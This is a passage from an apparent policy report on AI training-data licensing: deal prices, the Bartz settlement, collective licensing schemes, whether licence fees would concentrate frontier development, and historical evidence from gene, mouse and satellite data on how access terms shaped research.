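Licence prices vary widely among news publishers. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, could earn more than fifteen times as much from Meta each year as the Indian Express Group reportedly gets from OpenAI. Press Gazette's *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year in 2024. Smaller publishers may get no offer. An interviewee told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Google, by contrast, now pays over 400 publications through a pilot scheme, but hasn't said how much.

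Much of this money pays for retrieval rather than training. In retrieval, a chatbot looks up an article after a user asks a question and uses it in the answer. News Corp's deal with Meta covers both. It lets Meta retrieve new articles for its users and train on other material, such as archives, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal* (Roush, 2026). Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals, explains why training is becoming less common in them in *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026). A researcher who wants to train a small model on old articles needs only the archive, but none of the news deals in the table has a published price for the archive alone.

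Reddit's deals are unusual because its users keep the copyright in their posts and give the company a broad licence to pass them on. In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, the legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that Google and OpenAI are paying Reddit more for reliable access than for copyright permission. Reddit had signed data licences worth $203 million by early 2024, and Jia and colleagues report that none of this money went to the people who wrote the posts. Of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven paid the original creators. *Le Monde* is an exception, as its journalists' union secured them a quarter of the revenue.

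### Prices per book, image and token

A few deals can be converted into a price per work or per million tokens.

| Material | Reported price | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 a title | 75,000 words ≈ 100,000 tokens | About $50,000 per million tokens |
| *New York Times* | $20–25 million a year | 15 trillion tokens ÷ 316,000 years ≈ 47.5 million tokens a year | $420,000–$530,000 per million new tokens |
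| Freepik images | $6 million | ÷ 200 million images | About 3 cents an image |
| Independent music | €0.30–€2 a track | None needed | €0.30–€2 a track |
| Unpublished video | $1–4 a minute | × 60 | $60–240 an hour |

The book calculation assumes a fairly typical length. The newspaper calculation relies on an estimate by Sag and Peter Yu that the *Times* would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3. The newspaper result is best read as an upper limit, because it counts only new articles, while Amazon may also get older ones, and because part of the fee pays for the right to show *Times* material to customers.

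At HarperCollins' price, a thousand books would cost $5 million and supply about 100 million tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 150,000 times as much text. The books in Books3 would have cost almost $1 billion. At Freepik's reported two to four cents an image, the 5.85 billion images on LAION's list would cost between $117 million and $234 million. Nobody is known to have paid list price for that much material, and a buyer on this scale would expect a discount. A university that needed a few hundred books would have less bargaining power.

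### Why the *Bartz* settlement is not a licence price

The best-known price for a book is the roughly $3,000 per title that Anthropic agreed to pay in the *Bartz* settlement, which was approved on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 works, so the $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,109 each before legal fees and expenses. By April, rightsholders had claimed 440,490 of them. Money for unclaimed works goes to the other claimants, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites a calculation that each claimed work will therefore receive about $3,127 after fees and expenses. By default, authors split the payment equally with their publishers if the publishing contract is still in force. Anthropic is paying in four instalments that run into 2027, and several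 parties have appealed.

Anthropic was paying for past copying from pirate libraries, not for permission to train, because Judge Alsup had already ruled the training lawful. The court compared the payment per work with the damages a jury might award and noted that the payment was four times the usual minimum. In return, rightsholders gave up their claims over copying before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything Anthropic does after that date and over text its models produce, whereas a licence would have given Anthropic the right to keep using the books.

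The $3,000 also depends on which books qualified. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered the copyright in the United States in time. The settlement comes to about $210 for each pirated copy that Anthropic downloaded, though some of those copies were probably duplicates.

The settlement is more useful as evidence of what it costs to find rightsholders. The administrator collected contact details from authors' groups, more than 170 publishers and commercial databases, and notified potential claimants for 99.5 percent of the works. It estimated its expenses at about $15 million, or $31 a work. This weakens the argument that nobody can trace the owners of training data, at least for registered books, which are among the easiest works to trace. But $31 is about a thousand times what Freepik received for an image, and tracing the owner of a forum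 post would almost certainly cost more than the post is worth.

### What it would cost to pay the writers

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated what it would cost to pay people to produce each model's training data from scratch. Even at deliberately low wages, the data would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. They argue that paying the people who produced the data should be the largest expense in building a model.

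A rough calculation shows why the estimate is so high. Fifteen trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. At one cent a word, licensing them would cost more than $110 billion, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Kandpal and Raffel's figure is the cost of replacing the text. A licence would normally cost much less, because the text already exists, its owner can sell it to many developers, and people wrote much of it without expecting payment. HarperCollins' $5,000 comes to nearly seven cents a word, so prices on this scale are realistic for some books, but no developer could pay them for the whole web. The figure is better suited to arguing what writers deserve than to forecasting what licences would cost.

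### What the contracts allow

Most of the licences that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas catalogued are non-exclusive, so the seller can still license the same text to a researcher. They list News Corp's deal with OpenAI as an exception and say that exclusivity raised the price. News Corp has since licensed its journalism to Meta, so the exclusivity must have been limited.

Buyers usually get access to the text for a fixed period and don't own it. Some contracts also restrict how buyers can use it. Wiley's licence requires a controlled environment, and HarperCollins limits how much of a book the model may repeat word for word. Neither catalogue records whether buyers may share the text or whether sellers may audit its use. Both terms matter to researchers, who may need to share data with people checking their results.

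In its *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025), Australia's Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees for authors and publishers, describes a licence it sells to companies. The licence lets staff paste news articles into AI tools. Staff can't use the articles for anything else or make products for sale from them, and the company that runs the tool may not keep them. The Agency also lists preventing reuse for other purposes among its general concerns about AI licences. A seller with that concern is unlikely to let a researcher publish its text in an open dataset.

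Secrecy makes it hard for small buyers to tell whether a quoted price is reasonable. Small buyers also have less to offer in exchange. OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its own models, and it reportedly gave the Canadian publisher Village Media funding, credits and technical support, but a university has no comparable product to trade. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that such credits tie publishers to the buyer, because switching is expensive once a publisher has built the buyer's models into its systems.

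Some large buyers pay a flat fee for unlimited use. An executive at the magazine publisher People Inc. described its agreement with Meta as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal", according to Davies. Once Meta has paid, it can train another model on the same magazines at no extra cost. Contributors to ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing* worry that deals like these shut out smaller developers.

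### Collective licences and automatic payment

Several newer schemes are designed to avoid separate negotiations. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in 2025, lets websites state their licence terms in a form that crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can read. The organisation behind it also sells a collective licence and is renaming itself the Internet Licensing Collective. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reported on 12 November 2026 that the collective licence's first customer is Yahoo, which pays a blanket fee to use members' content in its AI search engine, Scout.

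Yahoo hasn't disclosed what it pays the collective for its licence, but the fee depends on revenue. The collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, says this lets new companies take part and pay more as they grow. It would also suit researchers with no revenue, but Yahoo's licence covers search, and there is no sign yet that a developer has bought one for training. An extract published by Deck (2026) explains that the collective divides the money according to how much of a publisher's content appears in answers and whether the answers credit the publisher.

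Other schemes also focus on retrieval. In March 2026 the News/Media Alliance, a trade group with about 2,200 member publishers, agreed an opt-in deal with the AI company Bria. Bria splits revenue equally with the publishers whose articles its customers use. Microsoft has opened a marketplace that pays publishers based on how their work is used. The search company Perplexity set aside $42.5 million for publishers whose work it uses in its browser and search results, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

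Pay-per-crawl charges crawlers for each page they collect. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began testing it in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with a price, which the crawler must agree to pay to receive the page. Website owners can also let particular crawlers in for free, which could include a university's. The payment covers a copy of the page, but whether it also covers training depends on the site's terms.

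### Is there an academic price?

Neither catalogue of deals lists an academic or nonprofit price for training a language model, or names a university or independent research group as a paying buyer. This is weak evidence of what sellers would accept, because small academic agreements rarely make the news and Jia and colleagues could not identify every buyer.

Researchers have been able to get text at academic prices for decades. The Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania has supplied them with text and speech collections since the 1990s, and it charges nonprofits less than companies. One of its collections contains about 1.8 million *New York Times* articles published between 1987 and 2007. Researchers can study such collections and train models on them but generally can't republish them.

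Australia comes closer to having a legal mechanism for setting academic prices. Its statutory licence for education lets schools and universities copy text and images before a price is settled, as long as they promise to pay fair compensation. If the two sides can't agree on a price, a tribunal decides, and its rates may differ between for-profit and not-for-profit institutions. The Copyright Agency says the licence covers some AI uses for educational purposes. The licence doesn't cover computer programs, and the Agency gives no price for training a model.

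### Can licensing reach small rightsholders?

Sag thinks the existing deals are weak evidence about whether developers could license everything they use. A developer can bargain with Condé Nast because one contract covers *Vogue*, *The New Yorker* and many other titles. A single article or post adds almost nothing to a model, so its value wouldn't cover the cost of negotiating. The large owners don't have enough text, as the 316,000-year calculation shows, and their text lacks the variety a general model needs.

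Sag doesn't expect a collective licence to solve this. American music societies can share out licence fees because they know which songs people play, and they don't have to send tiny payments to everyone else. Nobody can reliably tell which training texts shaped a model's answer, so a collective for language models would have to divide its income equally among perhaps hundreds of millions of people. If it collected $1 billion for 100 million of them, each would get $10 before costs. Sag compares this to a tax.

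Under newer schemes, software can record which articles a chatbot retrieves, so a collective can pay its members for retrieval much as a music society pays for songs. These records don't help with dividing training fees, but a collective could divide those by a cruder measure, such as the number of words each member supplied. That would be imprecise, but licensing doesn't require exact measurement. Australia's schools, for example, already pay for copying under a blanket scheme.

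Rightsholders' groups say the market is working and needs time. The Copyright Agency told the Australian government that it knew of no unmet demand for licences and had approached developers to ask what they needed. But it would hear little from researchers who never asked because they assumed they couldn't afford a licence. The Agency concedes that licensing for AI development is "still relatively nascent".

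There is good evidence that licensing is growing. Meta signed its first group of news publishers in December 2025 and News Corp three months later, and Google's scheme has expanded to hundreds of publications. A model by Mather Economics, which analyses data for publishers, predicts that collective licensing could eventually pay them 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. But much of the measured growth is in licensing for retrieval, and most of it has gone to organised publishers, so it doesn't show that developers could license the rest of the web for training.

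The Agency's best argument is that developers have little reason to buy a licence if they think they can copy the same text for free without being caught. A shortage of small training deals could therefore reflect weak enforcement as much as high transaction costs.

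## Would a licence requirement concentrate frontier development?

A licence requirement would make every developer that trains on copyrighted work buy licences, including those with very little money. Critics expect this to leave frontier development, the training of the most capable models, to the few companies that can afford the fees. Rightsholders reply that computing costs have already limited it to a few companies. Which side is closer to the truth depends largely on how large licence fees would be relative to a developer's other costs.

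### How a fee per work affects large and small developers

A fee charged per work is a fixed cost. A developer pays it for each work it copies, whatever the size of its model and however many customers it later finds, so two developers that train on the same books owe the same amount. The licence share shows how heavily the fee weighs on each of them. If L is the licence bill and C is all other training costs, then

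licence share = L / (L + C)

When L is the same for everyone, the share is highest for the developer with the smallest C.

Suppose a developer licenses 200,000 books, about as many as Books3 contained, at $3,000 each. L is then $600 million, not far below the total of the published deal prices that Jia and colleagues found. For a frontier developer with $1 billion in other costs, the licence share of total costs is 600/1,600, or 37.5 percent.

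A university group might train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations in total. A GPU, the kind of chip used for training, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the run would need about 58,000 GPU-hours. At $2.50 an hour, the computing would cost roughly $146,000. The licence would still cost $600 million, about 4,100 times as much, and make up 99.98 percent of the combined cost.

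The price is the least certain number here, because it comes from the *Bartz* settlement, which was not a licence. Microsoft agreed to pay $5,000 a title for HarperCollins books. At that price, the licences would cost $1 billion, or 50 percent of the frontier developer's total. Kandpal and Raffel use assumptions that give a very low price. They assume that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. A novel would then cost $150 to write, and 200,000 novels would cost $30 million. That is 3 percent of the frontier developer's total but about 200 times the university's computing bill.

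The university's $146,000 covers only the computing for one successful run, not salaries, failed runs or data preparation. If the true cost were ten times as high, the licence bill would still be about 400 times as large. The $2.50 hourly rental rate is illustrative, and actual rates vary by chip and contract. At $5 an hour the licence bill would be about 2,100 times the computing bill, and at $1.25 about 8,200 times. A fixed licence fee therefore becomes a bigger obstacle relative to other costs as computing gets cheaper.

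The example also assumes that both developers want the same books. A research group might manage with 2,000, which would cost $6 million, or 41 times its computing bill. On the other hand, 200,000 books contain only about 20 billion tokens, 1 percent of the university's 2 trillion, and the example treats the other 99 percent as free. A rule that also covered web pages would raise licensing costs for every developer.

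Finally, the calculation assigns the full cost of the licence to a single model. A company that trains ten models before its licence expires could spread that cost across them if its contract allowed it, but a university that trains one model could not.

### What changes if the fee is a share of revenue

If the law instead charged developers 5 percent of the revenue from their models, a frontier developer with $12 billion in revenue would owe $600 million, the same amount it owed for the books. The table compares the two rules, using an illustrative 5 percent rate and illustrative figures for the startup.

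| Developer | Other training costs | Revenue | Bill at $3,000 a book | Licence share | Bill at 5% of revenue | Licence share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | $1 billion | $12 billion | $600 million | 37.5% | $600 million | 37.5% |
| Startup | $10 million | $20 million | $600 million | 98.4% | $1 million | 9.1% |
| University group | $146,000 | None | $600 million | 99.98% | Nothing | 0% |

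Lowering the price per book helps the university much less than changing the rule. A 90 percent discount would leave it owing $60 million. The price would have to fall to about 73 cents a book for the licence to cost no more than the computing. Under the revenue rule, the university would owe nothing even if the government doubled the rate.

Percentage royalties are common in other cultural markets, according to *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament. But a well-funded startup that hasn't sold anything would also pay nothing, and a company that gives its model away to attract customers to its other products could argue that the model earns no revenue. A minimum fee would deal with both cases but bring back the fixed cost.

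### What frontier training costs

The $1 billion in the example is a projection. It is based on 2024 estimates that training the leading models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars, and that this cost was doubling about every nine months. Peukert reports that if this continued, the most expensive runs would pass $1 billion by 2027, though he is sceptical because the growth of new technologies usually levels off. For four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the estimates divide the development cost into staff (29 to 49 percent), hardware (47 to 65 percent) and energy (2 to 6 percent), with no category for the training text.

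If C is instead $300 million, in line with the estimate by Bengio and colleagues, the licence share in the example rises to 67 percent. But these companies can afford more than the cost of one system suggests, because they use the same data centres to train many models and serve their customers. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A $600 million licence is 0.6 percent of even $100 billion. A company already spending on that scale is unlikely to stop developing frontier models because of the cost of licensing books.

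The licence share also gives a rough idea of how many firms a market can support. Suppose AI companies equally split a fixed total profit before training costs, and each has to cover its training costs from its share. If every firm's costs rise from C to L + C, the number that can break even falls by a percentage equal to the licence share. At 37.5 percent, a market that could support eight firms would support five. The real drop would probably be smaller, because firms with fewer rivals can charge more.

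The firms most at risk are those just behind the leaders. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry*, by Abbott and Marar, reports that by March 2024 the French developer Mistral had raised $553 million, Cohere $435 million and AI21 Labs $321 million. None of them could have paid $600 million for books, even with all the money they had raised. Firms that train cheaply would also lose part of their advantage, because clever engineering reduces computing costs but not licence fees. Kandpal and Raffel estimate that writing GPT-4's training data from scratch would have cost 300 times as much as training the model, and 6,000 times as much for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its low training cost.

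A licence requirement could affect safety researchers even if it didn't affect the leading companies, because the models that outsiders can download mostly come from the firms just behind them. If the requirement removed some of those firms, frontier capabilities would hardly change, but researchers would have fewer strong models whose internals they could study.

### Do licensing deals favour the largest companies?

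Christian Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, expects private licensing to leave fewer companies controlling the supply of text and fewer buying it, which he calls "dual consolidation". In an essay for ProMarket, he points out that large content agreements take specialised staff to negotiate, audit and integrate. Only big AI companies can afford those staff, and only big publishers and platforms can bargain with those companies. A leading company with better data also attracts more users, whose behaviour supplies still more data, so new competitors start further behind.

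Peukert adds that developers have to keep buying data because it goes stale. In a field experiment he ran with colleagues, personalised news recommendations lost all their advantage after a day and a half without fresh data on what the user had clicked. He acknowledges that this is an extreme case, and it concerns readers' clicks rather than the text a language model learns from. The English a model learns from old novels stays useful for much longer. But a developer that wants its model to know about recent events has to keep paying for new text, and the one-off calculation above leaves out that recurring cost.

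He proposes a statutory or collective licence open to all developers on the same terms, so he objects to private bargaining rather than to payment. A licence requirement that left prices to negotiation would push more developers into the kind of market he describes.

His worry that a long contract could tie up an essential archive and keep rivals out has weak support so far. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, reviewed the public information about AI content deals and found exclusivity "extraordinarily rare". She concludes that while exclusivity remains rare, access to licensed data is unlikely to decide who wins. The concession is notable because Radsch, who directs a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, is a strong critic of the large technology companies.

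She herself argues that licensed text amplifies advantages these companies already have. She divides training data into data that a company's own services generate, data it licenses, data it collects from the web and synthetic data its models write. Google has all four. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and Google trains on YouTube material while telling other companies that doing so breaks its terms of service. A publisher that blocks Google from using its pages for AI answers also risks losing its place in Google's search results. Small developers have no such leverage, and unlike Microsoft and Google, they can't promise to cover their customers' legal costs if a rightsholder sues.

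A licence requirement would make the data advantages that Google and Meta already have more valuable. Carrier and Slater observe in *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (2025) that both companies' standard terms already let them train on what their users post, and that YouTube, Facebook and Instagram each have more than a billion users. Google has also spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books. If developers had to get consent for each web page, companies with their own supply of text would have the least to buy. Under a strict opt-in rule, access to text could matter more than its price, since a rival may be unable to get some text at any price.

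The timing of a new rule could have a similar effect. Today's leading developers built their models when almost nobody paid for web text. If a licence requirement applied only to future copying, they could keep those models and use them to generate synthetic training data. A newcomer would have to pay for its text or rent a model from a competitor. Carrier and Slater describe this as pulling up the ladder. A rule that also charged for past copying would avoid the problem, at least where the developer could still work out what it had copied.

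Radsch's paper also contains an argument for a clear rule, which is that legal uncertainty favours companies that can survive a lawsuit, while startups need certainty to attract investors. Ross Intelligence closed years before the appeals court ruled on its case. A small developer might well prefer a licence with a known, affordable price to a fair use defence it cannot afford to argue.

### Is data a barrier now?

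Alden Abbott and Satya Marar, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, think these fears are overblown. They describe a competitive market in which developers can buy datasets, license them or collect text from the web. Selling text to one developer doesn't use it up, so its owner has an incentive to sell it to others. New firms also keep entering the market. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals, but by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had produced models that beat the original version. The top five included models from Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese startup 01.AI. Abbott and Marar argue that so many firms could not have caught up so quickly if data were a serious barrier.

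The count is good evidence that data didn't stop firms from reaching GPT-4's level. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, which had advanced by the time the seventeenth laboratory reached that level. Usage was also much more concentrated than the list of laboratories suggests. By Abbott and Marar's own figures, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both based on OpenAI's models, together had 73.9 percent of the chatbot market in December 2025, and Google's Gemini had another 14.6 percent.

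A larger difficulty is that these firms entered a market in which most text was free. Abbott and Marar note that GPT-3 and Grok learned entirely from data publicly available on the web, and they list Common Crawl (an archive of web pages), LAION's image dataset and the Pile among the open resources that lower the cost of entry. A licence requirement would put a price on much of that material or remove it. Their evidence shows that data isn't much of a barrier without such a rule, but it doesn't show what would happen with one.

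They also warn that regulation usually has high fixed costs, which large firms can spread over more sales, and they oppose giving people property rights in their data partly for this reason. A fee per work is this kind of cost, so their argument suggests that a licence requirement would concentrate frontier development.

Abbott and Marar also define a barrier narrowly. In their view, the price of data is an ordinary capital cost, like the price of a factory, and counts as a barrier only if it harms consumers more than the government's attempt to remove it would. They also hold that a promising firm can raise the money from investors. This is reasonable for Mistral, but a university or a nonprofit laboratory can't raise money that way, since no investor expects to profit from a paper on how a model stores dangerous knowledge. A licence fee could leave competition between companies intact by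 their test and still stop independent researchers from training models.

### The rightsholders' answer

Copyhype (2025), a blog on copyright law that takes the side of rightsholders, replied to Carrier and Slater. It argues that writers should not be the only suppliers who have to work for free, since engineers, chip makers and power companies all charge AI developers and nobody calls their bills a threat to competition. The blog also argues that developers helped to create the difficulty they complain about. According to court records, Meta began to pursue licences but gave up after finding that a pirate library had most of the books it wanted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dismissed licensing as a "legal/practice/business slog".

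The view that computing is the main barrier at the frontier is well supported. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), Marcin Marciniak, a physicist at the University of Gdańsk, calls the capital needed to train and run advanced models the most immediate cause of concentration. Computing power produces better models, which bring in customers, whose money pays for the next data centre. He argues that researchers without this equipment can study smaller models but may be unable to check what companies claim about their largest ones. These researchers would still lack the equipment if every copyright obligation were removed.

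Even without a licence requirement, developers don't have equal access to text. Copyhype notes that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on books that it bought and scanned. That was probably much cheaper than licensing them, but few startups and no university laboratory could have afforded it.

Licence fees differ from chip costs in the way that matters most to researchers. A smaller training run needs fewer GPU-hours and so costs less, which is why a university can train a 7-billion-parameter model for $146,000. With a fee per book, the bill falls only if the group uses fewer books. Copyhype suggests that sellers could offer datasets in tiers at different prices, as software companies do, which would solve much of this problem. Carrier and Slater worry that rightsholders will neglect uses that matter to society but bring in little money, such as models trained "to study AI itself".

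Copyhype also quotes the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who argues that weak copyright can cause concentration. If nobody can charge for text, he reasons, only companies with another source of income, such as a search engine or social network funded by advertising, can afford to produce or curate it. An independent business that sells clean, well-organised datasets needs enforceable rights. This argument is plausible for specialised datasets that somebody has to be paid to make, but weaker for the billions of web pages that people have already written for other reasons.

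### Can developers license everything, or at least enough?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, claims that developers cannot feasibly identify all the rightsholders in the works used to train a large model. EFF adds that licensing that much material at the prices developers now pay would be too expensive for most potential competitors. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) accepts that a collective licence would reduce the cost of negotiating but expects significant hurdles to remain. By contrast, in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, Stratton (2025) disputes developers' claim that they cannot license the works they need.

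Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are talking about different works. Stratton's title refers to publishers' works, and the evidence there is fairly encouraging, since the *Bartz* administrator found potential claimants for nearly all the books in that settlement. Licensing books still takes some effort, though. Tech Policy Press' *How the Emerging Market for AI Training Data Is Eroding Big Tech’s “Fair Use” Copyright Defense* recounts that HarperCollins had to ask individual authors for permission before Microsoft could use their books. Carrier and Slater add that most books still in copyright are out of print, and that old publishing contracts often don't make clear whether the author or the publisher controls training rights.

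For the open web, the EFF is almost certainly right. Kandpal and Raffel point out that few web pages include the author's name in their metadata, and a name alone doesn't tell a developer where to send the money. Even a rich developer could not get individual consent for every page.

Licence fees would also be a problem, though only very high fees would ruin the largest companies. Kandpal and Raffel compared each developer's annual revenue with the cost of having its training data written from scratch at a deliberately low wage. For eight of ten organisations, the data would have cost more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and for three, more than all of it. They conclude that only the wealthiest companies could still train state-of-the-art models if they had to pay at that rate. Licences for existing text would normally cost less, and the leading developers' revenue has changed since the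 study, which covers models up to 2024. These differences probably affect the percentages more than the ranking, since the companies with the most revenue could most easily afford licences at any price.

Developers could not train on most of the web if a rule required individual consent for everything, but they would face a large but manageable bill if it covered only books and professional journalism. Most of the dispute over whether licensing is "possible" arises because people have different rules in mind.

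Some people hope that narrower models will avoid the problem. Abbott and Marar argue that developers increasingly need the right data rather than the most data. In their example, a face recognition system trained on 100,000 varied faces will do better in a large American city than one trained on a million faces from a single group. Peukert cites a study of 310 fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further on a small specialised dataset. Most beat GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks. A publisher or hospital with good data of its own can therefore produce something useful at modest cost.

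But fine-tuning begins with a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, which somebody had to get. Sag goes further and says that narrow models are no evidence about whether licensing could supply a frontier developer. That is a little too strong, since a good specialised model does show that less text is enough for some purposes. He is right that it doesn't show how to build a general model that can write code, discuss medicine and translate Hungarian. Narrow models would also do little to spread out frontier development, because they would give more companies something to sell while the general models they are built on still came from a few developers.

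### Would training move abroad?

Opponents of licensing often warn that developers would train in another country, and in the United States the worry is usually that China would get ahead. Shimel (2026), in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security*, describes how Washington adopted the AI industry's case for training without payment and linked access to copyrighted works with economic strength, military capability and competition with China. Shimel, who runs a publishing company, asks why the owners of private creative work should bear the cost of a national project. Even if American developers need the text to compete, that doesn't mean they need it for free. A government that thinks the training is vital could pay for the licences.

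The statistical evidence on relocation is thin. Peukert reviews cross-country studies and finds that research output, patents and new companies grow about 0.5 percent faster in countries with copyright exceptions for text and data mining. The studies control for population, wealth, research spending and the rule of law, but he warns that they can't isolate the effect of copyright. Countries that pass such exceptions may be keener on technology in general. The studies also measure how much research and business a country produces, not how many developers left.

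However, moving a training run is much easier than moving a company. A large developer can send its data to a foreign data centre without relocating its engineers, and Getty's abandoned claim in London shows how hard it can be to prove where training happened. A national licence requirement could therefore favour large developers even if the fee was low, because a startup that trained at home would pay it while foreign competitors sold to the same customers without paying.

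A government can largely prevent this by charging when a developer sells access to the model, as Open Future proposes. A developer that trains in Texas would then still owe the fee when it sells to customers in France. Peukert thinks European users may also prefer models trained on European-language text and European sources, which would give foreign companies a commercial reason to keep paying for that material. But a developer may decide that a small market isn't worth the fee and stay out. Researchers there might then be unable even to prompt the model.

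## What happened to research when other data was priced or closed?

Most claims about how a licence requirement would affect outside researchers are predictions. But economists have measured how research changed when the owners of other material, such as gene sequences and satellite images, changed its price or terms of use. The best studies compare material whose terms changed with similar material whose terms stayed the same, so that general trends in science don't distort the result.

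### Free access for academics, with conditions

Around 2000, two groups were racing to sequence the human genome. The Human Genome Project, a public effort, put its sequences online within a day of producing them. Celera, a private company, published a draft in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. The public project continued and had covered every gene in Celera's draft by 2003. In the meantime, Celera was the only source for 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of the total.

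Celera's contracts let academics use the data for non-commercial research and publish their results, but not pass the data on. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Celera also sold access to its database. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year, while universities and nonprofits paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene linking it to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 per public gene. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the public genes.

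Celera's terms don't explain all of that gap, because the public project had deliberately sequenced medically important genes early, which left Celera with genes that were less promising on average. Williams therefore followed individual genes over time and found that the number of papers on a gene jumped once its sequence became public. She also compared Celera's genes with each other. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene did not predict which year it was released. Scientists linked fewer of the later genes to a trait, and the difference lasted through 2009, roughly as if those genes had permanently lost a year of research. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent.

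This result casts doubt on whether a research exception would solve the problem, because Celera's terms already contained something like one. Williams suggests that academics stayed away partly because they were unsure what the terms allowed. One scientist didn't know whether she could share the data with her graduate students. Many others hoped their work would lead to a product, so they couldn't be certain it would remain non-commercial. An AI laboratory with a company partner would face the same doubt. But Williams's figures don't separate academic research from company research, so they don't show how much of the drop came from academics.

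The total loss to science may also have been smaller than 20 to 30 percent, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead. Surveys of biomedical researchers suggest that some do change projects when they can't get data. The study also doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The company's arrival may have sped up the public project, and Celera may have entered the race only because it expected to sell the data. Williams suggests that it might have worked better for a public body to buy out Celera's rights with a lump sum and release the sequences.

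### Who came in when access became cheaper

The chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice. The Cre-lox method switches a gene on or off in a chosen tissue, and the Onco method adds a gene that makes the mouse prone to cancer. Until the late 1990s, a university could legally use these mice only if it bought a costly licence, reported its progress to DuPont every year, and agreed to give DuPont a share of the income from any resulting product. Few universities accepted these terms. Some scientists shared mice informally, against their universities' advice, and others chose different projects.

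In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated new terms with DuPont for the use of Cre-lox and Onco mice. Researchers at nonprofit institutions then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) tracked citations to the papers that had introduced 2,171 mice, of which 130 were Cre-lox or Onco mice. The rest were made by other methods and their terms didn't change, so they served as the comparison group. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so citations are a reasonable measure of use.

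After the agreements, citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers rose by about 30 percent relative to the others, according to lecture slides by one of the researchers, Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*. Most of the growth came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited that mouse before rose by 38 percent, while the 13.5 percent rise among earlier users was too small to rule out chance. The newcomers also took the research in new directions. The number of citing papers with keywords not previously connected with that mouse rose by 26 percent, while the number with only familiar keywords did not increase.

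The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) offers an explanation. A laboratory with access will keep working on what it knows, but a newcomer with an odd idea won't pay a high upfront cost for an experiment that may lead nowhere. Much independent safety research is similarly speculative. The NIH agreements also changed the paperwork and DuPont's claim on later discoveries, so price alone doesn't explain the 30 percent. Murray and colleagues found no decline in the creation of new mice, though rightsholders might expect weaker protection to cause one.

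Satellite images are a second example of newcomers benefiting most. The US government's Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. In 1985 the government handed the programme and its archive to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and forbade buyers to share. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely. A study of how three places had changed over time would need at least six images, so its data bill fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had the images.

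*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles across and compared blocks that had many good images in the archive with the rest, before and after 1995. Clouds and technical faults had made the coverage uneven, and cheaper access should matter most where there were more images to buy. The number of papers about the well-photographed blocks roughly tripled relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose sixfold. These are large multiples of small numbers, since the average block had only 0.15 papers a year.

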